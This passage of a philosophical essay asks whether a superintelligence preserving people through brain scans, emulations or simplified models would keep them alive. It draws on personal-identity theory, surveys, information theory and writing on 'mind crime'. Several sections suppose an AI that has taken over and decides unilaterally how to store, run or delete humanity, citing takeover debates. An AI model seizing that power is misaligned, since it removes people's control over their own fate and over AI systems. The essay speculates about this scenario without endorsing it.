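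Other philosophers think that we survive through bodily continuity. On this view, you are a particular living organism, and you last as long as it does. This has the odd consequence that if a surgeon moved your brain into someone else's head, you would stay behind with an empty skull, and the other person would have a new brain. Anyone who can't believe that can say instead that you go wherever your brain goes. On either version, all three digital forms equally fail to preserve Dorothy, because her brain was sliced and imaged under a microscope and never put back together.

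Gradual replacement may be an exception. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes replacing a brain's parts gradually from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Living bodies replace their matter all the time, so a brain that exchanged its neurons for chips one by one might remain the same brain. But it might instead become a different object in the same place.

Whenever we have judged that someone survived or died, an organism has survived or died, as the bodily account predicts. This gives the account only limited support, because until now a person's mind and body have always continued together, so ordinary life gives us few chances to find out which of them we were tracking.

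A third possibility is that identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul, which psychological and physical continuity don't guarantee. Even if the emulation matched Dorothy in every respect, whether it was her would then be an open question. It would also be open for the prototype and the abstract model. The superintelligence could treat continuity as evidence of identity, which would favour the emulation, but that evidence comes from people whose minds and bodies stayed together.

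Kent warns against dismissing a further fact about identity just because we can't imagine what it would be. Before anyone knew about DNA, a sensible person might have thought that if a woman had had several partners, her child's father was simply whoever acted as the father and was treated as one. Then geneticists discovered a fact about fatherhood that many societies now care about. A future theory of consciousness might similarly persuade people that a person can have only one successor, even when two candidates work identically, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never the original. The analogy shows that such a discovery is possible, but not that it's likely. Genetics also didn't end disagreement about whether genes or years of care make somebody a father.

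Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the transfers between bodies that philosophers have long discussed. If so, whether people think an uploaded mind is the same person should depend mostly on their general view of identity, and hardly at all on the fact that the mind runs on a computer.

### What philosophers say

In a 2020 survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival, and 18% gave some other answer. The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 23% of them completed the survey. Only a random sixth of those were assigned the uploading question. The others who answered it had chosen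 to take extra questions, so the sample was partly self-selected and the results are only a rough guide to philosophers' views.

The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. The answers were closer, with 40% saying the person dies and 35% saying the person survives. On personal identity in general, 44% favoured a psychological view, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view.

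So more philosophers hold a psychological view than think people would survive uploading. Those who hold a psychological view but deny survival may not be contradicting themselves. Some may think that psychological continuity needs the right kind of cause and that copying isn't one. Others may doubt that an emulation would have a mind at all, since only 39% agreed that some future AI systems will be conscious. Someone who answers "death" might mean either that the computer contains nobody or that it contains somebody else.

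### Several copies, and survival by degrees

If the superintelligence runs two equally faithful emulations of Dorothy at once, they can't both be her. If they were, they would be the same person as each other, but one can be asleep while the other is awake.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that in cases like this there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. A more common solution is to add a rule that a successor is you only if you have no other successor at the time, but this rule has strange results. If the superintelligence starts one emulation of Dorothy on Monday, after her death, she survives. If it starts another on Tuesday in a different building, she ceases to exist, although nothing has happened to the first machine.

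The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted such a rule and concluded that survival in the strict sense isn't what we should care about. If you were about to divide in two, you would have no reason to pay someone to destroy one half so that you would count as surviving as the other. He thought psychological connection is what matters, so Dorothy has reason to care about a future mind as far as her memories, character, beliefs and desires carry over into it, whether or not that mind is strictly her. This connection comes in degrees, and she can have it with several copies at once.

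On Parfit's view, a simplified Dorothy could preserve part of what matters, and extra copies wouldn't harm her, but they might harm other people. Kent points out that scanning one brain and copying the emulation many times would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains. A superintelligence that only counted happy lives might therefore fill its computers with copies of Dorothy and leave her brother without any successor.

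The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks Parfit undervalues the brain. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) discusses two of his examples. In one, a soldier's superiors have chosen him for a fatal mission. They will make a replica of him first, and he must decide beforehand which of the two will go. McMahan thinks most people would send the replica. In the other, a missile is about to hit the Pentagon, and an employee has a minute to transmit the blueprint of his body to a replicating booth in Alaska. Most people think it would be better to leave a replica than nothing.

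If both reactions are right, a replica is worth something to you, but less than the survival of your own brain. Iglesias and colleagues tentatively suggest that you have most reason to care about a future being with your brain, less about a conscious being with only your psychology, and least about an unconscious program that behaves like you. Each of these connections comes in degrees, so a program that imitates you very well might matter more to you than a future self with hardly any of your mind left.

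The examples are weak evidence for this ranking. The soldier probably pictures himself as the man who walks out of the scanner, which assumes the point in dispute. The employee may want a replica for his children's sake rather than his own.

### Removing Dorothy a piece at a time

If survival comes in degrees, we can ask how much of it each simplification destroys. Suppose the superintelligence starts with a full emulation of Dorothy and changes it in stages, using the human template to fill any gaps:

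1. It simplifies her simulated body and the early stages of her sight and hearing, in ways she doesn't notice.
2. It replaces groups of neurons with simpler parts that send the same signals to the rest of her brain.
3. It deletes memories that she would never have recalled, such as the view from her cab on an ordinary Thursday in 1998.
4. It removes her skills, including the cornet and her knowledge of the bus routes.
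5. It removes her other memories of her life, including the dog bite and the quarrel.
6. It replaces her character, so that she is no longer grumpy or afraid of dogs.
7. It replaces her values and attachments, including her ideas about what families owe each other and whatever she still feels for her brother.

Only the template is left, and it isn't Dorothy, just as Emma wasn't any of the volunteers whose scans were used to make her. The superintelligence would reach the same template if it started with Dorothy's brother, and one mind can't be both of them.

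On the bodily account, Dorothy was gone before the first change. If identity is a further fact, she could disappear at any stage, or might never have been in the computer. On the psychological account, she survives the first two changes if the simpler parts still support her mental states, but she is lost at some point after that.

There need not be a sharp line between versions that are still the same person and versions that aren't. The superintelligence could divide the series into a million tiny changes, and it's hard to believe that any one of them would end a person's existence. Someone who believes in a further fact about identity can insist that one of them does, even if nobody could find out which. Otherwise, we can say that the middle cases have no definite answer, as with Mogensen's half-gold statue. It would be uncomfortable to tell Dorothy this if she wants to know whether she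 will wake up. Parfit's view works better for the middle cases, because we can say exactly what remains of her and she can care about the result accordingly, though she still has to decide how much each part matters to her.

The speed of the changes matters too. Suppose the superintelligence spreads them over a thousand years while the emulation is running. Each day's mind inherits almost everything from the previous day's, so an unbroken chain connects Dorothy to the template-like mind at the end. If the superintelligence does the same to her brother, it finishes with two indistinguishable minds. If such chains determine identity, one is Dorothy and the other is her brother, but neither keeps anything that people who knew them would care about. Philosophers call such a chain continuity and the direct links between a mind at two different times connectedness. This case suggests that Dorothy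 should mainly want connectedness.

Dorothy would probably miss her knowledge of bus routes least, though a professional musician might rank skills much higher. Memories and values are harder to compare. One successor might remember Dorothy's whole life but not care about anyone in it, while another might have forgotten most of the events but still be loyal to the same people and ashamed of the same things. The second seems closer to her, partly because her values determine what she would want a successor to do. But many of her attachments depend on her memories. If she forgets the argument about the house, her resentment either disappears or turns into a dislike of her brother that she can't explain.

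So the memories that support Dorothy's closest relationships probably matter much more than their share of the storage would suggest. She is the obvious person to say how bad each loss would be, if the superintelligence asks her before it deletes anything.

### Forgetting and dementia

People lose most of their memories in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old example in which a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If identity required direct memory, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman. That is impossible, which is one reason psychological accounts of identity now rely on chains of causes and on more than memory.

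A superintelligence might defend a simplified copy by arguing that people survive the loss of many memories. A woman of 61 has forgotten nearly everything that happened to her when she was six, and nobody thinks the six-year-old has died. By the same reasoning, her copy could forget a bit more and still be her.

One difference is that forgetting an event often leaves its effects in place. Dorothy could forget that a dog bit her and still cross the road when she sees one, but a copy that takes its reactions from the template would stop to pat it. She also forgot her childhood slowly, while acquiring new memories and interests. Deleting the same amount overnight would leave her as weakly connected to the person she was yesterday as she is now to the person she was at six. She has also kept the same body throughout, which on the bodily account is the only reason she is still the same person.

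Dementia is a closer comparison, because it removes much more than it replaces. Families often go on treating someone as their mother after she has stopped recognising them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a person can't exist without being intelligent and self-conscious. Olson and Witt reject that view in *Against Person Essentialism*, partly because it doesn't easily account for the mental powers that human beings with dementia still have.

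Even if Dorothy would survive severe dementia, a badly simplified copy of her wouldn't therefore be acceptable. People dread dementia even though they expect to be alive while they have it. The copy would have lost as much, and it would lack the continuing body that makes us confident a dementia patient is still the same individual.

Iglesias and colleagues imagine a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a language model on all her work and gives it an outline of the ending, and her spouse runs it after her death. They argue that it could be rational for her to spend her last lucid months on the model if she expects it to write more like her than she soon will. They also assume that the model has no experiences, so it finishes her book more or less as she intended but doesn't extend her life.

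### Whether a scan would contain her memories

Everything so far assumes that the superintelligence can get Dorothy's memories out of her brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this. They found 33 of them through a list of people who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 through abstracts for a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the people contacted in the first group and 7% in the second responded.

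Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer (about 46%) agreed that it would be possible in principle to read at least one specific memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its molecules, and 32% disagreed.

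Other questions concerned animal brains preserved with chemicals and then cooled, under ideal conditions. The median neuroscientist gave a 41% chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some of its long-term memories, but few answers were near 41%, because they clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 40% for the chance that someone could, in theory, use the brain's structure to create an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". It rose to 62% if scientists had also made detailed electrical recordings of that animal's brain cells.

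The respondents may not be typical, but the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain preservation had no special reason to reply. One of the three researchers works at a foundation devoted to preserving people. Still, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give a superintelligence a practical reason to record the activity in Dorothy's brain before scanning it. If the scan misses something her memories depend on, the recordings might help replace it.

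### Rebuilding someone from letters

Dorothy's mother was never scanned, and all that is left of her is a box of letters, a few minutes of video and two children who remember her differently. Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, notes that reconstructing a person from an old brain scan is much like ordinary uploading after a delay. Reconstructing someone from letters is different because letters contain much less information than a scan.

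Suppose the mother's character also consisted of 100 yes-or-no dispositions, and her letters reveal 30 of them. If the other 70 could equally well go either way, about 10^21 different women fit the letters. If instead 90% of people give the usual answer to each question, the superintelligence can do much better by guessing that answer every time, which produces a prototype with a short list of variations. It would get about 63 of the 70 right on average, but would have only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of getting them all right. Its mistakes would also be serious, because each would replace an unusual trait she never wrote about with the usual one.

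Her children's memories would fill some of the gaps, but they record how she seemed to them. Dorothy remembers her mother promising her the house, but her brother does not. If the superintelligence believes Dorothy, the new mother will "remember" making the promise. That memory comes from Dorothy's mind, not her mother's, so it doesn't connect the new woman to the original.

People already build crude digital versions of the dead. Iglesias and colleagues describe how Eugenia Kuyda founded the chatbot company Replika after a driver killed her friend Roman Mazurenko. She said his digital double's replies were "spot on" and talking to it was "sort of therapeutic".

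### A copy that nobody can tell apart

If the reconstructed mother satisfied both her children, some people would say that she was good enough and that nobody else was entitled to object. They can point out that we always judge identity by resemblance. When a friend comes back from holiday, we recognize her by her face and her stories, without asking for further proof.

We can usually recognize a friend by how they act because hardly anyone could imitate them or would try. But if a superintelligence designs a version of a woman to convince her children that she is their mother, their belief is much weaker evidence that she is the same person. The superintelligence could even test thousands of versions on simulations of the children and keep the one they never questioned.

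Failing to find a difference between a copy and the original is evidence that they are the same only if the search would probably have found any difference that existed. Dorothy's brother may remember little more than his mother's voice and her opinions about the neighbours, so a copy of her would have to match only those to pass his test. As witnesses die and letters go missing, the reconstruction gets less accurate, but the test gets easier because more women would fit the evidence that remains. For an ancestor whom everyone has forgotten, any woman of the right period would pass.

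A superintelligence with a scan could do far better by comparing a copy of Dorothy with the original, synapse by synapse. A match would be strong evidence that the copy resembled her, but two copies could both match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that you are the criminal, but your fingerprints aren't what makes you the person you are.

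If the brother only wants to hear his mother's voice at Christmas, a copy that nobody can tell apart from her may still be good enough for him.

### Surviving as a type

Suppose the superintelligence keeps no record of Dorothy, but its sample of humanity includes a woman who would agree with her on 95 out of 100 questions. Soares wouldn't count keeping a facsimile of humanity as sparing us, and Dorothy could likewise say that keeping this woman doesn't spare her. On Parfit's view the two women are not connected, because Dorothy's memories and beliefs didn't cause any of the woman's. If Dorothy learned that someone equally similar to her already lived in Bradford, she would probably be no less afraid of dying.

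It might help to think of a person as something like a novel, which survives as long as any copy does. An exact emulation would then preserve Dorothy however many other copies there were. The woman in the sample is more like a different novel with a similar plot, so she doesn't count as a copy. The comparison is limited, though, because a novel loses nothing by sitting unread, whereas Dorothy wants more experiences.

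She may want other things as well. Iglesias and colleagues distinguish the wish for more experience from the wishes to leave a mark on the world and to support particular people. A similar woman could satisfy some of these other wishes. If Dorothy wants there still to be bad cornet players in ten thousand years, or wants her brother to have somebody who laughs at his jokes, she has reason to be glad the woman will exist, just as people have reasons of this kind when they leave money to a brass band. But if Dorothy wants to be there when her brother finally apologises, the woman in the sample can't satisfy that wish.

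## Storing the full record while running something simpler

A superintelligence may not know whether it will ever want Dorothy Pell herself. It could store her full scan and run only what it needs at the time. That might be an emulation of her, a simple model that predicts which shifts she would work, or nothing.

The closest existing proposal concerns AI systems, not people. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers permanently store enough information about their most advanced AIs to reconstruct them, so that somebody could later revive them and give them better lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI's running budget on this may be reasonable.

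### What a model can't give back

The argument for the mixed policy runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence that has Dorothy's scan can make a simpler model of her whenever it wants one.
2. If it keeps only the model, it can't get the scan back.
3. It doesn't know which details of her it will want later.
4. Storing the scan takes few resources.
5. So it should keep the scan, whatever it chooses to run.

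The second step follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be Dorothy's brain, Y her scan, and Z a model that the superintelligence makes from the scan alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is again mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. In the words of *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

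Suppose the scan captures 95 of Dorothy's 100 yes-or-no dispositions and the model keeps 60. If either answer was equally likely for each disposition, the scan holds 95 bits about her and the model holds 60. No amount of study would let a superintelligence recover more than those 60 bits from the model alone.

The proof is short, and it also shows how much deleting the scan would lose. We can add up what the scan and the model together reveal about Dorothy in two different orders:

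I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "to someone who already has". The second term is zero because the model comes entirely from the scan, so it reveals nothing new to someone who has the scan. The last term can't be negative, so the scan reveals at least as much as the model. The last term is also the information lost by keeping only the model, which is 35 bits in this example.

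The theorem assumes that no information arrives from elsewhere. If Dorothy's brother remembers two of the answers that the model left out, the superintelligence can get back up to 62. But relying on him is risky, because he may die or forget. Lossless compression is safe. *Quantum information theory* shows that a record has lost nothing about its source if and only if someone could reconstruct the source from it.

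### When the scan is worth its storage

Let p be the chance that the superintelligence will later want details that the model leaves out, V the value of having them then, and C the cost of storage. Keeping the scan is worthwhile when

p × V > C

Suppose everyone's compressed scans take up 700,000 tonnes of DNA, and spare copies, shielding and repairs raise this to 7 million tonnes. Suppose also that the superintelligence might one day meet a civilisation that would trade an asteroid ten kilometres across for the original people, but would give nothing for simplified models. An asteroid that size contains about a trillion tonnes of material. If the superintelligence puts the chance of such a trade at 1 in 1,000, the scans are worth a billion tonnes on average, about 140 times the material needed to store them.

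The answer depends heavily on how much it stores:

| What it keeps for everyone | Matter needed, including copies and repairs | Smallest chance that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed scans | 7 million tonnes | 1 in 140,000 |
| Uncompressed scans | 900 million tonnes | 1 in 1,100 |
| Uncompressed scans with thirty colours for different molecules | 27 billion tonnes | 1 in 37 |

At odds of 1 in 1,000, uncompressed scans would only just be worth keeping, and the coloured ones wouldn't be.

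Here p is the chance that the superintelligence will want the particular people who were scanned, rather than people in general. If a buyer would be just as happy with invented people, the scans add nothing. A superintelligence that was certain it would only ever forecast bus traffic should delete them. One that is uncertain has reason to keep them, because it can delete them later, when it knows more, but can't undo a deletion.

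In the 2025 debate on AI takeover, a commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that uploads have more option value than living people because they are "tradeable to the widest variety of beings". If some buyers want people in their original surroundings, the AI can rebuild the solar system afterwards. This is a more convincing reason to keep scans instead of models than to upload people who are alive and well. The AI can make a model from a scan for any buyer who prefers one, but the case for uploading living people is based only on the AI's interests.

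### Getting the scans and using them

The example above assumes that the scans already exist. Making them could take far more resources. Greenblatt's guess is a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources, mostly lost through delay. That could amount to hundreds of millions of stars, vastly more than an asteroid. An impatient AI, or one racing its rivals, would mind the delay even more. The option-value argument is therefore much stronger for keeping scans than for making them.

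A young AI could put off devoting resources to scanning by keeping people alive until it had better scanners. Greenblatt suggested a similar delay for shelters, in which the AI would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, then pause only long enough to move people in safely. The AI could also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime and scan them later, although neuroscientists disagree about how much memory a preserved brain keeps. If someone's brain decayed during a violent takeover, no later scan could recover their mind.

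The scan may also miss something important. The data-processing inequality applies to the step from brain to scan as well as from scan to model, so no later superintelligence could work out Dorothy's five missing dispositions from her scan. The superintelligence that scanned her might not discover the gap until her brain was gone. The best precaution is to keep other evidence, such as recordings of her brain activity, her letters and any leftover tissue. Before scanning everyone else, the superintelligence could also try the method on a few volunteers and compare their emulations with records of how they used to behave.

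Even a perfect scan might not help Dorothy if nobody ever runs it. One reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that a paused upload is effectively dead, because the AI is very unlikely to meet anyone who would want it running. Greenblatt agreed that an upload is effectively dead if nobody ever restarts it. He expected AIs to run some uploads, but Dorothy's might not be among them.

Her chance of ever waking up depends on how long the archive lasts and whether anyone wants to run her emulation. Suppose that in any thousand years there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone starts it and a 1 in 100 chance that her file is lost or deleted. She then has about a 9% chance of ever waking up. If better storage cuts the risk of loss to 1 in 10,000 and interest in her stays the same, her chance rises to about 91%.

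The option to run Dorothy from her full record never expires. That makes the policy attractive to the superintelligence, but it could be bad for Dorothy, because there is always a reason to wait a little longer. If the superintelligence is keeping her for her own sake, it should set a date for running her.

### Models that might be people

The reason given so far for running something simpler is that it saves resources. There is also a moral reason, since a detailed model of a person might be a person.

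Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harming conscious minds inside a computer's own processes. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate people to blackmail someone who cares about them, or to make people outside the computer wonder whether they themselves are simulated.

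A superintelligence could commit mind crime without meaning any harm, just by trying to make good predictions. *Mindcrime*, an introduction to the subject on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, compares this to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, weight and engine power. An engineer needs one that calculates the flow of air over the wings, and as its predictions get better, the calculation looks more and more like a detailed simulation of a plane in flight. Similarly, a model of a person might work more and more like a mind as its predictions improve.

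In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky applied this to what people say about consciousness. The most accurate model of Dorothy has to predict that she will claim to have experiences. The surest way to predict this and everything else she might say may be to reproduce the processes that make her say it. The model would then claim to be conscious for much the same reason she does. It could matter morally even if it isn't Dorothy, since it could be a new person who believes she is Dorothy.

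A superintelligence that wanted to know why Dorothy avoids her brother might try a thousand explanations, run a slightly different model of her for each, and erase the models that predicted badly. Doing this for all eight billion people now alive would take eight trillion models. If the models were conscious, the erasures would kill about a thousand times as many people as are now alive, and some of the models would have suffered because the explanations they tested involved misery.

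Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows whether a model that uses abstractions and averages in place of a brain's detail could be conscious, though it would be very convenient if it couldn't. The parts that a programmer labels "abstract" still affect the other parts, and the whole system might still have experiences. This is another case of the grain problem, and a wrong guess could mean killing someone.

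The physicist Markus Müller disagrees that erasing such a model would kill anyone. In *Law without law* (2019), he proposes that an observer is an abstract pattern of information, and that what she is likely to experience next depends on mathematics that holds whether or not anyone simulates her. A program whose only outside input is random numbers just displays what happens to her. Even if it shows her being tortured, he argues, running it is no worse than watching a documentary about a war. But if the programmers talk to her or interfere, they help determine her future, and torturing her is a real crime.

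This wouldn't excuse a superintelligence that gave a model of Dorothy her brother's latest letter, because the model would then receive information from outside. The theory is also awkward for preservation, because if running a sealed simulation of a miserable life harms nobody, running one of a pleasant life presumably benefits nobody. Müller offered the theory to show that such an approach is possible, so a superintelligence would need much better evidence before relying on it to decide how to treat people.

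### Testing that a model isn't a person

Yudkowsky's solution was a "nonperson predicate", a test that a computer can apply to a program and that returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "not a person" for a person.

A test that always returns "don't know" meets this requirement but is useless. A useful test would also confirm that some useful models are not people. It should quickly clear the six numbers in Dorothy's glasses prescription, and perhaps a model of how many passengers her bus will carry. It probably shouldn't clear a model that could convince her brother for twenty years that it was Dorothy. The superintelligence could use several tests, since one correct "not a person" result is enough to clear a model.

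In principle, this does not require a full theory of consciousness, because the designer only has to recognise some programs that are definitely not conscious. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could clear up only half of their confusion about consciousness, and he admitted that he had no useful test.

Arbital gives several reasons why a test for ruling out programs that create conscious minds would be hard to find. Philosophers disagree about which programs are conscious. Approving whole categories of program doesn't work either, because even a simulation of stars and planets could in theory act as a computer that runs a person if it were large enough. A superintelligence that wants accurate predictions will also look for the best method the test still allows. If the test blocks every obvious way of modelling a mind, the next best way is quite likely to be a loophole that creates a kind of mind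 the designers never thought of.

A superintelligence left to solve the problem itself would have to come to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way, according to a reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Butnaru, a later commenter, added that the test must not involve mind crime while examining a program. If the test works by running the program, the harm may occur before the result is known.

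The test would still let a superintelligence think about people. One commenter on the essay distinguished banning a hypothesis from banning some ways of considering it. A superintelligence could work out general facts about how Dorothy would behave without simulating her thoughts step by step. Arbital mentions a more cautious alternative of building AIs that don't model minds in detail at all. But such an AI would have trouble checking that an emulation worked properly, so this approach wouldn't suit an AI whose job was to preserve people.

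### Avoiding the middle

A caring superintelligence wants its predictive models to have no experiences and its preserved people to have them. A nonperson predicate helps only with the models, because it can return "not a person" or "don't know" but can't confirm that something is a person. To preserve Dorothy, the superintelligence needs good evidence that the mind it runs will have experiences.

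Many programs would be unsuitable for either purpose. If a superintelligence accepted the illustrative probabilities used earlier, it would give a simplified Dorothy that kept only a global workspace a 30% chance of being conscious. That is far too high for a model it plans to run a thousand times and erase. It is also only half the 60% chance for a full emulation on the same computer, so the simplified model would be a poor way to keep her alive.

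This would give a superintelligence that cared about experience a reason to avoid simplified minds, the middle option between emulating everyone and keeping only statistics. It would make forecasts with models so crude that they almost certainly feel nothing, and it would make its emulations of the people it wanted to preserve as detailed as it could. It could make both kinds of program from the stored scans.

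Creating a conscious model is harder to avoid when a superintelligence is trying to establish consent. To predict whether Dorothy would accept uploading on reflection, it might need a model of her that could itself be conscious, and nobody would have asked for that model's consent. If Dorothy is alive and able to answer, the superintelligence would do better to ask her, even if her answer is less considered than the predicted one.

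### Consent, copies and deletion

Dorothy might let the superintelligence store her scan but not run it, or run one emulation but not a thousand. So consent she gives once, before the scan, shouldn't cover every later use of it.

Even sincere consent can be a poor safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone might engineer a mind to consent, or that an unusually compliant person might copy himself until the copies formed a huge exploited underclass. With an archive of everyone, a superintelligence could easily find the most compliant of eight billion people and run a million copies of him, all of whom would agree to work. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also want to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

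A stored scan can protect people against changes to their minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could examine later modifications and veto them. Suppose the superintelligence removes Dorothy's resentment of her brother, and she says she is delighted. Her approval may only be a result of the change, so the superintelligence could start the earlier Dorothy, show her what had happened, and let her object. But this would create a second Dorothy, who might not want to be switched off afterwards.

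Deleting a scan that has never run ends Dorothy's chance of waking, but it doesn't interrupt anybody's life. Arbital describes erasing a conscious program while it is running as murder. A superintelligence could save the program's final state so that it could be resumed later. Bostrom and Shulman would ideally do this whenever an AI shuts down.

Storing eight trillion final states would take a lot of space. As a fallback, Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing what someone would need to work out each final state exactly. For a version of Dorothy, that might be her original scan, the simulation program, any random numbers it used, and a log of everything she saw and heard. This could save a great deal of space, but to recover her final state, the superintelligence would have to run her whole life again. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, a second run produces a second set of experiences, so if she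 had suffered, the superintelligence would have to make her suffer again before it could help her.

Stored minds can't suffer, but someone could steal their files and run them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that software piracy could amount to kidnapping when the software is a person. A thief who copied the whole archive could run the people in it as workers, torture them to blackmail whoever cared about them, or experiment on one copy of Dorothy to find the best way to manipulate the others. The mixed policy creates this risk by keeping full scans, and the calculation above leaves it out by assuming that the archive is secure.

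Several safeguards would take few resources. The superintelligence could encrypt the archive and give each running emulation a way to pause itself or ask for help. Bostrom and Shulman also describe an inspector, a digital mind that could look at everything inside a computer, report any abuse, and discard its memories to protect the occupants' privacy. If each inspector needed as much computing as one emulated person and watched a thousand of them, inspection would add 0.1% to the computing. The budget Bostrom and Shulman suggest for storing final states would add about another 0.1%.

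So a superintelligence would probably have enough resources to protect the people in its archive if it cared about them. If it didn't, it would have no reason to devote even those resources to them, and if it held all the power, nobody could force it to allow inspections. People who have to decide about a scan before they know whether the superintelligence cares about them could reasonably refuse. If Dorothy refused, a superintelligence that respected her wishes would leave her out, which would make its archive smaller by one person in eight billion.
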